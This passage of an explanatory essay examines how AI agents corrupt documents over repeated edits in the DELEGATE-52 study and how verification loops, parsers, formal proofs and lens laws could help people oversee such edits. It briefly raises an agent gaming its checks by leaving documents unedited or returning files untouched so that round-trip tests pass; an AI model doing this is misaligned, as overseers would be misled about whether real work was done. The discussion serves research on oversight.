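Varying the edits had a much larger effect. In 50 of the domains, the researchers compared the usual rotation of edits with ten repetitions of a single edit. GPT 5.4 scored about 94 after the first round trip in both cases. After the tenth, it scored 87.1 with the repeated edit and 66.9 with varied edits. The other three models compared showed gaps of 18 to 23 points. The researchers think that a model repeating an edit settles into a stable cycle. This makes sense if each kind of edit tends to damage particular things. An agent that drops the treasurer's comments whenever it converts the ledger has none left to drop the second time, but a different edit may damage the dates.

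Repeating one conversion many times is therefore a poor test of an agent that will do mixed work. Such repetition may also partly explain why damage slowed in the main experiment, where most environments ran out of new edits before the tenth round trip.

Damage continued in much longer runs, though more slowly, and none of the four models levelled off. In runs of 100 interactions, which reused the same edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100.

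The researchers also tried the method on six photographs with nine image models, and the best final score was about 30. That score is harder to interpret than the text results because the scoring program compared pixels, colours and visual structure, and some of the edits had no exact inverse. In one example, the model is asked to turn green leaves to autumn colours and then to make them "more spring-like green", which doesn't specify the original green.

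### Why tools did not help

Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by 2.7 to 9.1 points after 20 interactions. We might have expected them to do better, because in the main experiment a model has to write out the edited document itself and can make a mistake in any line it copies. An agent that can run programs could avoid much of this copying.

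The models often chose not to write programs. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code and 49% by writing out files, while GPT 4.1 used code alone for 10%. With tools, the models read two to five times as many tokens as without them, but they could ignore distractors and opened fewer than a quarter of them. For GPT 5.4, the harm from using tools appeared immediately, with a gap of 5.1 points after the first round trip that narrowed to 3.2 by the tenth.

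This evidence comes from a very basic setup. The model had to change something before finishing, but it didn't have to compare the new file with the old one. It could have written a program to count the entries or check the totals, but it wasn't prompted to.

Microsoft made a similar point in its clarification, which was online by mid-May 2026. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says the tool setup should not be treated as representative of production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and software built for a particular kind of document. This is plausible, but the clarification gives no measurements of such systems. It repeats that strong models lost 19% to 34% over 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues argue that real work is harder than their simulation, since people use larger files, surrounded by more irrelevant material, and often give incomplete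 instructions. The April data don't show whether the safeguards in production systems would outweigh the added difficulty of real work.

### Better setups since April 2026

Later experiments on other tasks suggest how much a model's harness, the software that supplies its tools and manages its work, can change the result. In *ReFigBench* (2026), published in September, models rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides. With the same prompt, changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 1.4 points out of 100. A more specialised workflow raised the score by 3.2 points in OpenAI's Codex but lowered it by 2.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code. In November, *RIFT* (2026) reported a larger effect in a test where agents reconstruct interactive simulations. Claude Code's structured tools and frequent checks raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, from 39.71 to 43.82. These differences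 are modest compared with the 28.5 points that GPT 5.4 lost in DELEGATE-52, though neither experiment measured damage to existing documents.

The way a harness applies an edit may matter more. An agent can identify the passage to change by quoting it or by giving its line number. If someone has added a line at the top of the ledger, the quoted text still identifies the train fare, but the old line number now points to the entry for paper. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this in September with 640 edits to 224 code files. After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the old text failed cleanly, so the agent could learn of the problem and try again. An agent that quotes also doesn't have to rewrite the whole file, which is how GPT 5.4 made about half its edits when it had tools. Quoting is less useful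 for an edit like splitting the ledger, where nearly every line has to move.

A verification loop goes further and tests the result before accepting it. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (August 2026) describes one for making web pages accessible to people with disabilities. A program counts a page's accessibility faults, applies the model's change and counts again. It keeps the change only if there are fewer faults and no new kinds of fault. Otherwise it restores the page and prompts the model to try again, up to a total of three attempts. When the researchers fed the loop 126 deliberately harmful changes, it rejected every one and left each page byte-for-byte identical to the original. These changes were prepared for the test and were not a model's own mistakes, but the result shows that a loop can prevent damage even when every proposed change is harmful.

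Chen and colleagues built a stricter system for papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format. It turns the request into a contract that specifies what may change in a particular version of the file, prepares a preview, and saves exactly that preview or nothing. In 144 trials, reported in November, it saved none of the faults the researchers had planted. When a second language model reviewed the contracts, the permissions improved in 7 of 48, but the agent completed its task in 46 of 48 cases with or without the review. The researchers limit their conclusion to the faults they tested in small, local edits.

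None of these experiments used DELEGATE-52, so it is unclear how much of the damage a good verification loop would prevent. A loop can reject only the errors its check detects. For example, a loop that tested only whether every entry balances would still accept the ledger without the pizza.

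## Whether parseable and executable formats are easier to oversee

A verification loop can test more in a ledger than in a letter, because a program can split the ledger into entries and amounts. This suggests that people who delegate work should keep it, where they can, in formats that a computer can parse or run. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Structured formats supply invariants that a program can check.
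2. Those invariants catch the errors that matter.
3. Checking them costs less than reading the document.
4. The work is therefore easier to oversee.

Saying that such formats are easier to oversee is different from saying that agents make fewer errors in them. Both imply fewer errors in the finished work, so they are easy to confuse. If an agent makes *n* errors and the overseer catches a fraction *c* of them, *n*(1 − *c*) remain. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in a year's ledgers and a program catches 15, leaving five. The agent also makes three errors in the treasurer's Python scripts, which nobody checks, so all three remain. The scripts end up with fewer errors, but the ledgers are easier to oversee. DELEGATE-52 mostly provides evidence about *n*, the number of errors agents make.

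### Where the invariants come from

A parser by itself supplies few invariants. The ledger's balance check comes from bookkeeping, which records every amount twice. A table of members' phone numbers also parses, but no number in it depends on any other, so only a comparison with the old table would show that an agent had changed a digit. A letter that lists four expenses and their total does contain a relation to check, although a program would first have to find the figures in the text. The first premise therefore holds best for records that store the same fact twice, and for other parseable documents it holds only if someone keeps the old version.

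The second premise is weaker, even for software, which programmers can check more thoroughly than almost any other document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A tool can look for crashes in any program, because hardly any program is supposed to crash. But a rule such as "nobody may approve their own reimbursement" applies to one program, and perhaps nobody has written it down. The misfiled train fare is a similar error, because it breaks the treasurer's rule about what counts as travel, and the ledger format doesn't include that rule.

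### Results by domain

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain in which most models were ready. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost without loss, and Microsoft later put the average loss at less than 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. More than 80% of the combinations of model and domain finished with a score of 80 or lower.

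All 52 domains have parsers, so these failures all happened in parseable documents. A parseable format is therefore not enough to protect a file. The experiment included no unparseable documents, so it can't show how much worse the models would have done with them.

Laban and colleagues compared documents more and less like prose, using single round trips with GPT 5.2. They measured naturalness by the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", and repetitiveness by the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once. They give the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. Repetitiveness had an effect of +0.26 and naturalness −0.26. The effects of numbers (+0.16) and of punctuation and other symbols (+0.12) were smaller still.

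All of these effects are small. If scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.26 would mean that a random result from the better group would score higher than one from the worse group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Repetitiveness is therefore a weak predictor of whether an agent will damage a document.

The averages for the five domain categories also don't fit a simple rule that more structure means fewer errors. Structural density in the table is the share of characters that are neither letters nor spaces.

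| Category | Score after one round trip | Naturalness | Repetitiveness | Structural density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Engineering | 97.3 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Code and Configuration | 95.6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Creative and Media | 94.4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Structured Records | 91.5 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Everyday | 89.9 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Structured Records, which include accounting ledgers, scored almost three points below Creative and Media, even though they are less like prose and contain more symbols. Repetitiveness matches the order of the scores more closely, but with only five categories, that could easily be chance.

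Another weakness of the comparison is that each domain has its own scoring program. The block-removal test requires a program to deduct at least a proportionate amount for missing content, but it sets no maximum. One program may therefore deduct far more than another for similar damage, and a three-point gap could partly reflect stricter scoring. Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain Python's lead, because the same test implies that models losing a tenth of the blocks in their Python files would have scored 90 or lower.

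### Why models do so well in Python

One possible explanation is training data, since models have seen an enormous amount of Python. When choosing domains, Laban and colleagues counted the files in each format on GitHub as a rough measure of how much training data exists, but a format's popularity isn't among the five document properties they compared with scores.

Another explanation is that, after the initial training on text, developers can reward a model automatically whenever a program confirms that its answer is right, for example when its code passes a set of tests. Laban and colleagues note that their results fit earlier findings that models do best where developers can define such rewards.

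Python benefits both from being common online and from developers rewarding models for editing it, so we can't tell from its lead which matters more. The category scores suggest that these two factors don't fully explain the differences between formats. GPT 5.2 did better in Science and Engineering than in Code and Configuration, although code is surely more common online than crystallography files, and it seems unlikely that many developers reward models for editing the latter. Models also did well on chess games and molecule files, which are repetitive and full of symbols, so some formats may be easier to copy correctly.

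The models had no tools in the main experiment, so being able to run the code can't have helped them directly. If executability helped, it must have done so through training.

If the amount of training data matters most, the treasurer could make an agent's work worse by moving the ledger into a tidy but obscure format. If automatic rewards matter more, developers could improve results in other domains by building checkers and using them to train models. Laban and colleagues propose using their own domains this way, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unedited. A better test of these explanations would present the same facts in several formats that are equally easy to check but differ in popularity. DELEGATE-52 uses different documents for each format, so it can't separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

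### Parsers against AI judges

DELEGATE-52 had no human overseers, so it provides no direct evidence on whether people catch more errors in structured formats. Its most relevant evidence is a comparison between its parser-based scoring programs and eight measures that work on any text. Laban and colleagues ranked 9,851 returned documents, spread evenly across domains and levels of damage, by each measure and checked how closely each ranking matched the one from the scoring programs.

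GPT 5.4 came closest to matching the parser scores. It read the original and the returned document and rated their equivalence from 0 to 100, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores. But many of the documents were easy to judge because they had come back much shorter or longer than the original. Among the roughly 4,600 whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation fell to 0.47. This was only modestly better than simple measures of overlapping characters or words, which reached about 0.40 on the same documents.

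AI judges and embeddings tended to score damaged documents too highly when the documents still looked like the original. This is a serious weakness because when newer models damage a document, they mostly corrupt content instead of deleting it.

However, GPT 5.4 was measured against the parser's score, so the correlation of 0.47 shows that the two often disagreed, but not which was right. If an agent deleted the treasurer's comment about a missing receipt and the parser skipped comments, a judge that lowered its rating would be correct but would count as less accurate. To find out which method is more accurate, people would have to mark the errors independently and compare both methods with their marks. DocOps did something similar on a smaller scale by having a doctoral student inspect the results of its checking programs.

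The judge also had to rate each pair of documents with a single number. It might have done better if asked to list every changed amount, and newer models are probably better judges. The comparison is decent evidence against relying on a quick overall rating from an AI model, but it doesn't rule out more careful uses of one.

### What it costs to build a checker

Once a parser exists, running it costs almost nothing. Laban and colleagues estimate that GPT 5.4's judgments cost about $4 per 1,000, enough to have roughly doubled the budget of their experiment. But a single judgment costs less than a cent, which hardly matters to a treasurer with one ledger. For that treasurer, a parser is cheaper only if someone has already built it.

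The researchers built the 52 scoring programs with existing software where they could, including a chess library and a calendar library. They also made the programs tolerate small formatting errors, such as a different style of quotation mark.

Scoring a document also requires deciding how much each part matters. In recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. These weights seem sensible in general, but losing a tip that warns about an allergy could matter more than losing an ingredient. A parser can't determine which loss matters more, because that depends on who will use the recipe.

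The block-removal test is a useful minimum standard, but a crude program that only counted the ledger's entries could pass it. With one of the five entries missing, the program would give a score of 0.8, the highest the test allows. It would also give a perfect score to a ledger in which every amount was wrong. Laban and colleagues say they calibrated the weights for corruption as well as loss, but the pass mark they give covers only removed blocks.

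Their other checks were better at finding false alarms than missed errors. While building each domain's program, they inspected round trips that scored below 0.1, looked for good documents that the program had wrongly rejected, and fixed the cause. A damaged document that wrongly scored high would not have triggered an inspection. A more direct way to measure missed errors would be to plant wrong amounts, as the DocOps researchers planted faults, and count how many the program caught.

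AI agents did much of the programming under human direction, which probably made it feasible to write 52 parsers. The researchers also chose favourable cases, giving priority among more than 100 candidate domains to formats that had clear syntax and were manageable to evaluate. They included fiction, but had to adapt a separate evaluation method designed for creative writing.

The third premise therefore depends on how many people share a format. A good checker for a common ledger format could save thousands of treasurers some reading. A treasurer with a homemade spreadsheet layout could ask an agent to write a checker for it, but would then need a reason to trust the checker.

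### From parsing to proof

If an agent changes a plus sign to a minus sign in the Python script that adds up the treasurer's expenses, the script still parses, but running it on the four expenses in the ledger gives the wrong total.

To prove how a program behaves on every input, people need a formal semantics, which is an exact mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide such questions for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one.

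Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which state exactly what a proof must establish. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks every step.

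Nobody has to read those 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. This is the best case for the third premise, since running the checker takes far less work than reading the proof.

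The project also gives the second premise some support. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and some others were logic errors.

Still, the proved properties are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and OpenNET notes that they don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program runs) or faulty hardware. Relying on RISC-V is also a practical limitation because x86 processors are much more widely used, though harder to model, as Leip (2026)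 points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

More importantly, a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. A library that silently dropped every second record from a file could satisfy the no-crash property, just as a ledger missing its pizza entry passes the balance check.

Claude proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it conforms to a published standard. This was possible because people had already specified the correct behaviour. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known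 edge cases. These runs are ordinary testing, but they are useful because a proof can't show that the formal description matches the real CPython.

Broader properties require more specification, and people have to get it right. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the code that encrypts messages in Signal, including a proof that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust. This cuts the reading by a factor of 250, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review, and the proof checker can't check whether they describe what Signal's users need.

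Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider this the main bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but their examples are convincing. In one benchmark, specifications written by frontier models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the actual code. In another test, researchers asked a model to formalise a deliberately wrong piece of algebra that began with 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false result became a valid but useless theorem.

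These examples support a limited version of the argument's conclusion. Work in a parseable or executable format is easier to oversee in the respects that someone has specified correctly, but people still have to read the specification and judge everything it leaves out. How much this helps depends on the document. For the ledger, a short specification can cover the amounts, balances and comparison with the old file, so the treasurer could skip most of the rereading. The treasurer would still have to find out what the train journey was for to check the fare's category.

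## Lenses: laws for editing a document through a partial view

People can write some specifications once and reuse them for many documents. Among the shortest of these are the lens laws, two equations that apply whenever someone edits a partial view of a document and a program writes the changes back into the full version.

Database researchers studied this problem first. A database view is a stored query that shows some of the data in a form that suits a particular user. *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) explains that reading through a view is easy but editing through one is hard, because usually more than one change to the database would produce the requested change in the view. The paper sets two conditions for choosing among these changes. The updated database must show the edited view, and an edit that changes nothing in the view must change nothing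 in the database. In the paper's example, a user asks to replace one manager with another, but the request happens to have no effect on the current list of managers. A program that responded by adding an employee to every department would meet the first condition, since the list would still be correct, but not the second.

In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007) brought the problem to programming languages. They wanted to keep bookmarks synchronized between web browsers that store them in different formats. Their solution was the lens, a pair of functions that work in opposite directions.

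### Get and put

The first function, *get*, extracts a view *v* from a source *s*. The second, *put*, takes the old source and an edited view and returns an updated source. *Put* needs the old source because the view leaves information out.

Suppose the treasurer's ledger also has a receipt number and a memo for each entry.

| Entry | Out of | Into | Receipt | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant received | Grants 1,000 | Cash 1,000 | 201 | |
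| Paper | Cash 40 | Office 40 | 202 | |
| Train fare | Cash 60 | Travel 60 | | ask for the receipt |
| Pizza | Cash 120 | Events 120 | 203 | volunteers' evening |
| Server | Cash 80 | Hosting 80 | 204 | renew in May |

Here *get* removes the last two columns. For each row of the edited view, *put* looks up the entry of the same name in the old ledger and copies its receipt number and memo. A new entry gets blanks, and an entry that is missing from the view disappears from the ledger. (This assumes that no two entries share a name.)

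Foster and colleagues require two laws:

- GetPut: *put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)) = *s*
- PutGet: *get*(*put*(*s*, *v*)) = *v*

GetPut requires the ledger to stay the same if the treasurer opens the view and saves it without changes. In the example, *put* finds all five names in the old ledger and restores every receipt number and memo, so the law holds.

PutGet rules out lost or altered edits. Suppose the treasurer moves the train fare from Travel to Events in the view. *Put* writes "Events 60" into the ledger and copies "ask for the receipt" beside it. *Get* then removes the last two columns and returns the view the treasurer saved.

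Each law catches a fault that the other misses. A *put* that ignores the view and always returns the old ledger satisfies GetPut but fails PutGet once someone edits the view. It behaves like the agent that returns every file untouched, which a round-trip check would pass. A *put* that ignores the old ledger and builds a new one from the view, with every memo blank, satisfies PutGet but fails GetPut.

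PutGet also fails if the view shows something the source can't store. Suppose the view included closing cash, and the treasurer changed it from 700 to 710. The ledger doesn't store that number, so the next *get* would show 700 again. To prevent this, *put* could reject any view whose closing cash doesn't match its entries. But the laws are easy to satisfy if *put* can reject views. Foster and colleagues note that a *put* that accepts only unchanged views obeys both, whatever *get* does. They therefore also want a lens to be total, meaning that *put* must accept every view that people have agreed to permit.

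Even a total lens will record a wrong category. The laws also don't specify what happens to the other entries' memos once the view has changed, since GetPut applies only to an unchanged view.

### Repeating and undoing an edit

Together, the two laws imply that saving the same view twice has the same effect as saving it once. Let *s*′ = *put*(*s*, *v*).

1. By PutGet, *get*(*s*′) = *v*, so *put*(*s*′, *v*) = *put*(*s*′, *get*(*s*′)).
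2. By GetPut, *put*(*s*′, *get*(*s*′)) = *s*′.

This result, *put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *v*) = *put*(*s*, *v*), is called PutTwice. It is useful when an agent loses its connection and can't tell whether its last edit went through. The agent can safely resend a complete view containing one pizza, whereas resending an instruction to add a row for the pizza might record it twice.

A stronger law, PutPut, covers two different edits in a row:

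*put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *v*′) = *put*(*s*, *v*′)

The PutPut law requires that saving two views in a row give the same result as saving only the second. Foster and colleagues treat this law as optional, and the treasurer's lens breaks it. Suppose *v* is the view without the train fare, and *v*′ is the original view.

1. Saving *v* deletes the train fare from the ledger, along with its memo.
2. Saving *v*′ adds the train fare again. *Put* looks for the entry in the current ledger, doesn't find it and leaves the memo blank.
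3. Saving *v*′ directly into the original ledger would have changed nothing, so "ask for the receipt" would still be there.

The two sides of the equation differ by one memo, although the lens obeys GetPut and PutGet. Foster and colleagues found the same behaviour in one of their own basic lenses. They thought it reasonable for changing an entry to have a different effect from removing it and adding it back, so they kept the lens and did not require PutPut.

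The failure matters for round trips. With GetPut and PutPut together, restoring the old view restores the whole source:

*put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *get*(*s*)) = *put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)) = *s*

Nakano (2019), in *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws*, calls this property Undoability. In this round trip, the backward step restores the old view. A treasurer who deleted the train fare and then restored it would find no difference between the views, but comparing the full ledgers would reveal the missing memo.

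Sometimes an edit should leave a trace even after someone undoes it. For example, an auditor may want a ledger to include a count of its revisions, which would be useless if it went down after an undo. *Categories of tagged lenses* (Wilson, 2026) gives small examples of such records, and different examples break different lens laws.

| Hidden record in the ledger | PutGet | GetPut | PutPut |
|---|---|---|---|
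| Counts every save | holds | fails | fails |
| Counts only saves that change the view | holds | holds | fails |
| Marks that someone has saved the file at least once | holds | fails | holds |

Counting only real changes is probably the best choice for the auditor, since the ledger still obeys the two basic laws. A program that tested PutPut or Undoability on this ledger would have to ignore the counter, or it would report a fault after every pair of edits. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States* (Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that researchers on view updating consider PutPut too strong for many practical transformations.

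### Complements and bookkeeping files

The treasurer could avoid losing memos by keeping receipt numbers and memos in a separate list, indexed by entry name, where they would stay even after the entry left the ledger. If the treasurer deleted the train fare and then added it back, *put* would restore its memo, "ask for the receipt". This version obeys PutPut because each save replaces the visible columns and leaves the list unchanged. But if the treasurer deletes the pizza and months later adds an unrelated entry also called Pizza, the new entry will inherit receipt number 203.

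The list is a complement, meaning that it records enough of what the view leaves out that someone with both can reconstruct the source. Bancilhon and Spyratos define a complement as a function *c* for which no two different sources give the same pair (*get*(*s*), *c*(*s*)), so different sources with the same view must have different complements. A reversible edit needs this injectivity, and storing a complement beside a lossy view therefore makes the view reversible.

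The full source is always a complement, though a wasteful one. An agent that secretly keeps a copy of the old ledger is using the full source as its complement. Smaller complements are usually possible, but Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that a view has more than one minimal complement unless it shows everything or nothing.

The choice of complement determines what an edit does to the source. For example, a database might record employees, departments and managers, with one manager per department and one department per manager. The view shows which manager runs which department. One complement records each employee's department, and another records each employee's manager. Someone then edits the view so that two managers swap departments. If *put* keeps the first complement constant, the employees stay in their departments and get new managers. If it keeps the second constant, they move with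 their managers to the other department. Both results match the edited view, so both satisfy PutGet.

Bancilhon and Spyratos assume that users may combine any two permitted edits and can always return the view to its earlier state. They also require *put* to give the same result whether users make two edits separately or as one. They prove that every *put* that meets these conditions keeps some complement constant. *The impact of the constant complement approach towards view updating* (Lechtenbörger, 2003) later showed that keeping a complement constant works precisely when users can undo all the effects of their view edits by making further ones.

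Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, replied that there are other reasonable ways to translate edits to a view if users don't need to be able to undo every edit. The treasurer's first *put*, which deletes a memo along with its entry, is an example. Many people would expect that behaviour, and it avoids giving an old receipt number to a new pizza.

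Laban and colleagues use complements in DELEGATE-52, though they call them bookkeeping files. Suppose an edit sorts the five sections of a report alphabetically. All 120 original orders give the same sorted report, so nobody can recover the original order from it alone. To make such edits reversible, the researchers have the model write the original order to a separate file, `original_order.csv`. Their design rules also require a record of the order when an edit splits or merges files. For example, the backward step for the Hack Club ledger merges the category files by date, but dates can't determine the order of two entries made on the same day.

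These bookkeeping files differ from the complement of a lens in two ways. First, the model writes the file itself, so a mistake there can scramble a report whose sections are all intact. Second, nobody edits the report between the forward and backward steps. In real work, someone might sort the sections, delete one and then ask for the original order. The bookkeeping file would then list a section that no longer exists. A plain inverse has no rule for that case, but a lens does, because *put* must accept edited views.

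### Harmless differences and two-way formats

The laws so far require exact equality, which is stricter than most people need. If *put* returned the treasurer's ledger with two spaces where there used to be one, GetPut would fail. A quotient lens replaces equality with an equivalence relation, written ~, which treats documents as the same if they differ only in harmless ways:

*put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)) ~ *s* and *get*(*put*(*s*, *v*)) ~ *v*

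*Get* and *put* must also return equivalent results for equivalent inputs. If *s* ~ *s*′, for instance, then *get*(*s*) ~ *get*(*s*′). Without this condition, a harmless difference between inputs could produce a real difference between outputs. For example, *get* might parse an extra space as the start of a new column and place the amounts under the wrong headings.

This condition can easily fail, as an example from October 2026 shows. In *Your documentation quality is your AI quality now*, Balter (2026) wrote the same short vacation policy twice in Word, once with Word's heading and list styles and once with large bold type and hand-typed numbers. The two versions looked the same on screen. Balter then converted both to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and lists with symbols. The first became a heading and a numbered list, while the second became a bold sentence and two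 paragraphs that happened to start with numbers. So "looks the same on screen" is not a suitable equivalence relation for this converter, even though most people would consider the two Word files interchangeable.

The parsers in DELEGATE-52 also use an equivalence relation when they ignore spacing. Like those parsers, quotient lenses can't detect changes that their relation ignores. If the relation ignores memos, an agent can erase every memo and still satisfy the laws.

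Word and Markdown also show why a view is sometimes the wrong model. A view contains nothing that the source lacks, but each of these formats can hold information that the other cannot. A Word file can contain reviewers' comments and page layout. A Markdown file records whether its author marked list items with hyphens or asterisks, which makes no difference in Word.

A symmetric lens treats the two formats equally. It has a function for each direction, and each one takes the new version of one file and the old version of the other. If *w* is a Word file and *m* a Markdown file, two of the laws are:

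- *toWord*(*toMarkdown*(*w*, *m*), *w*) = *w*
- *toMarkdown*(*toWord*(*m*, *w*), *m*) = *m*

The first law says that if someone updates the Markdown from the Word file and sends it straight back, the Word file must not change, so its comments must survive even though they never appeared in the Markdown. *Bidirectionalization For The Common People* (Dončević, Brčić and Mlinarić, 2025) describes the simple kind of symmetric lens that these laws come from. The original symmetric lenses are more general but have to store a complement.

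Ordinary converters often don't work this way. Balter maintains two, one from Word to Markdown and one from Markdown to Word, and AI agents can use both. Each builds its output from the input file alone. Balter warns that the round trip loses information. If a legal department returns a Word file with comments, the converter to Markdown drops them. A symmetric lens would carry the comments over from the old Word file, but it would still need a rule for comments on deleted sentences.

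No lens can supply information that neither file contains. *Notions of Bidirectional Computation and Entangled State Monads* (Abou-Saleh, Cheney and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two lists of composers. One records names, nationalities and dates, and the other records only names and nationalities. If someone adds "Bach, Germany" to the second list, the first needs dates, but several composers are named Bach. A conventional lens fills in a default such as "????-????". The paper shows how a lens could instead offer all the possible matches, or ask the user and remember the answer. For delegated work, asking seems better than guessing, as long as the questions are rare enough that people still read them.

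### Languages that guarantee the laws

No program can decide whether an arbitrary *get* and *put* obey the laws. According to Nakano, this is why researchers have developed special languages for writing lenses.

These languages start from a few small lenses whose laws people have proved by hand. They also provide combinators, which are ways of joining lenses that preserve the laws. Suppose one lens hides the ledger's memos and receipt numbers, and a second shows only the Travel rows of the result. To write an edited view back, the combined lens first puts the Travel rows into the three-column table and then puts that table into the ledger. GetPut for the combination takes two steps, where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second lens:

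1. *put*<sub>2</sub>(*get*<sub>1</sub>(*s*), *get*<sub>2</sub>(*get*<sub>1</sub>(*s*))) = *get*<sub>1</sub>(*s*), by GetPut for the second lens.
2. *put*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *get*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)) = *s*, by GetPut for the first.

The argument works for any two lenses that fit together, so nobody has to repeat it for each new combination.

A lens's type specifies exactly which sources and views it accepts, and the types of two lenses determine whether they fit together. The second lens must accept only views whose rows are all Travel rows. If the treasurer moved the train fare to Events in this view, the row would vanish the next time *get* ran, which would violate PutGet. The lens must therefore reject that edit, and the treasurer has to make it in the full three-column view. In the language that Foster and colleagues designed, every expression with a valid type obeys GetPut and PutGet. Types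 also guarantee totality, except for lenses that refer to themselves, which need a separate proof.

Boomerang is a language of this kind for text. Dončević and colleagues describe three of its basic lenses, which copy, insert and delete text. Combined, they can turn "John;Doe;35;New York" into "Name: John Doe, Age: 35, City: New York". In the other direction, the inserting lens removes the text it added and the deleting lens restores the text it removed, so the programmer writes one description for both directions.

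The drawback is that programmers have to learn a new language and connect it to their existing software. Dončević and colleagues think this has kept lenses out of ordinary use, so they built a library, Bifrons, for the widely used C#. People who combine its ready-made lenses don't need to test them. Anyone who writes a new lens supplies sample data for the library's templates, which test the lens against the laws. Such tests are easier than a proof but much weaker, since a few chosen samples can miss faults that many generated ones might find.

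One of the paper's own examples contains an error that the laws can't detect. It sets birthday reminders a day early by subtracting one from the day of the month. For someone born on the first, this gives day 0, a flaw noted in the paper. Adding one back still gives the right birthday, so GetPut holds even though the reminder is useless.

### Three ways to use a lens for oversight

Research on lenses and research on AI editing seem to have had little contact. Laban and colleagues trace their round trips to machine translation and don't discuss lenses. Dončević and colleagues write for software engineers, and Wilson studies the mathematics of the laws. None of these papers tests lenses as a safeguard on an AI agent's edits, so the guarantees in the table follow from the laws and not from experiments.

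| Arrangement | What people have to trust | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits only the view, and trusted code writes it back | *get* and *put* | The ledger shows exactly the view the agent saved, and hidden content changes only as *put* allows |
| The agent writes the lens, and people test or prove its laws | The tests or the proof checker, and their own judgement of what the lens should do | With a proof, the laws hold for every permitted ledger and view. With tests, they held for the inputs tried |
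| The agent acts as *put*, and a program checks each result | *get* and the comparison program | This particular ledger shows the requested view |

The first arrangement gives the strongest protection because an agent that never writes the memos can't miscopy them. The agent could still delete a row, and the memo with it, unless *put* rejected deletions the treasurer hadn't requested. The treasurer can also review the edited view without rereading the whole ledger.

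However, hiding information can lead the agent to make worse decisions. If a memo says that the train journey was to a supplier, an agent that can't see the memo is more likely to choose the wrong category. A better lens would show the memos but reject any changes to them.

This arrangement becomes harder when several agents edit different views of the same source. Matsuda and colleagues describe a to-do list with one view for unfinished tasks and another for tasks due today. If someone adds "Buy egg", due today, to the first view, it should also appear in the second. The pair of views then differs from the pair the user saved, which violates PutGet even though nothing has gone wrong. They solve this by letting each user specify only what they meant to change. Suppose two views both show the number 5. If someone changes the first to 7 without caring about the second, both can become 7. If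 another person wants the second to stay at 5, no source can satisfy both, and the lens reports a conflict instead of silently overriding one of them.

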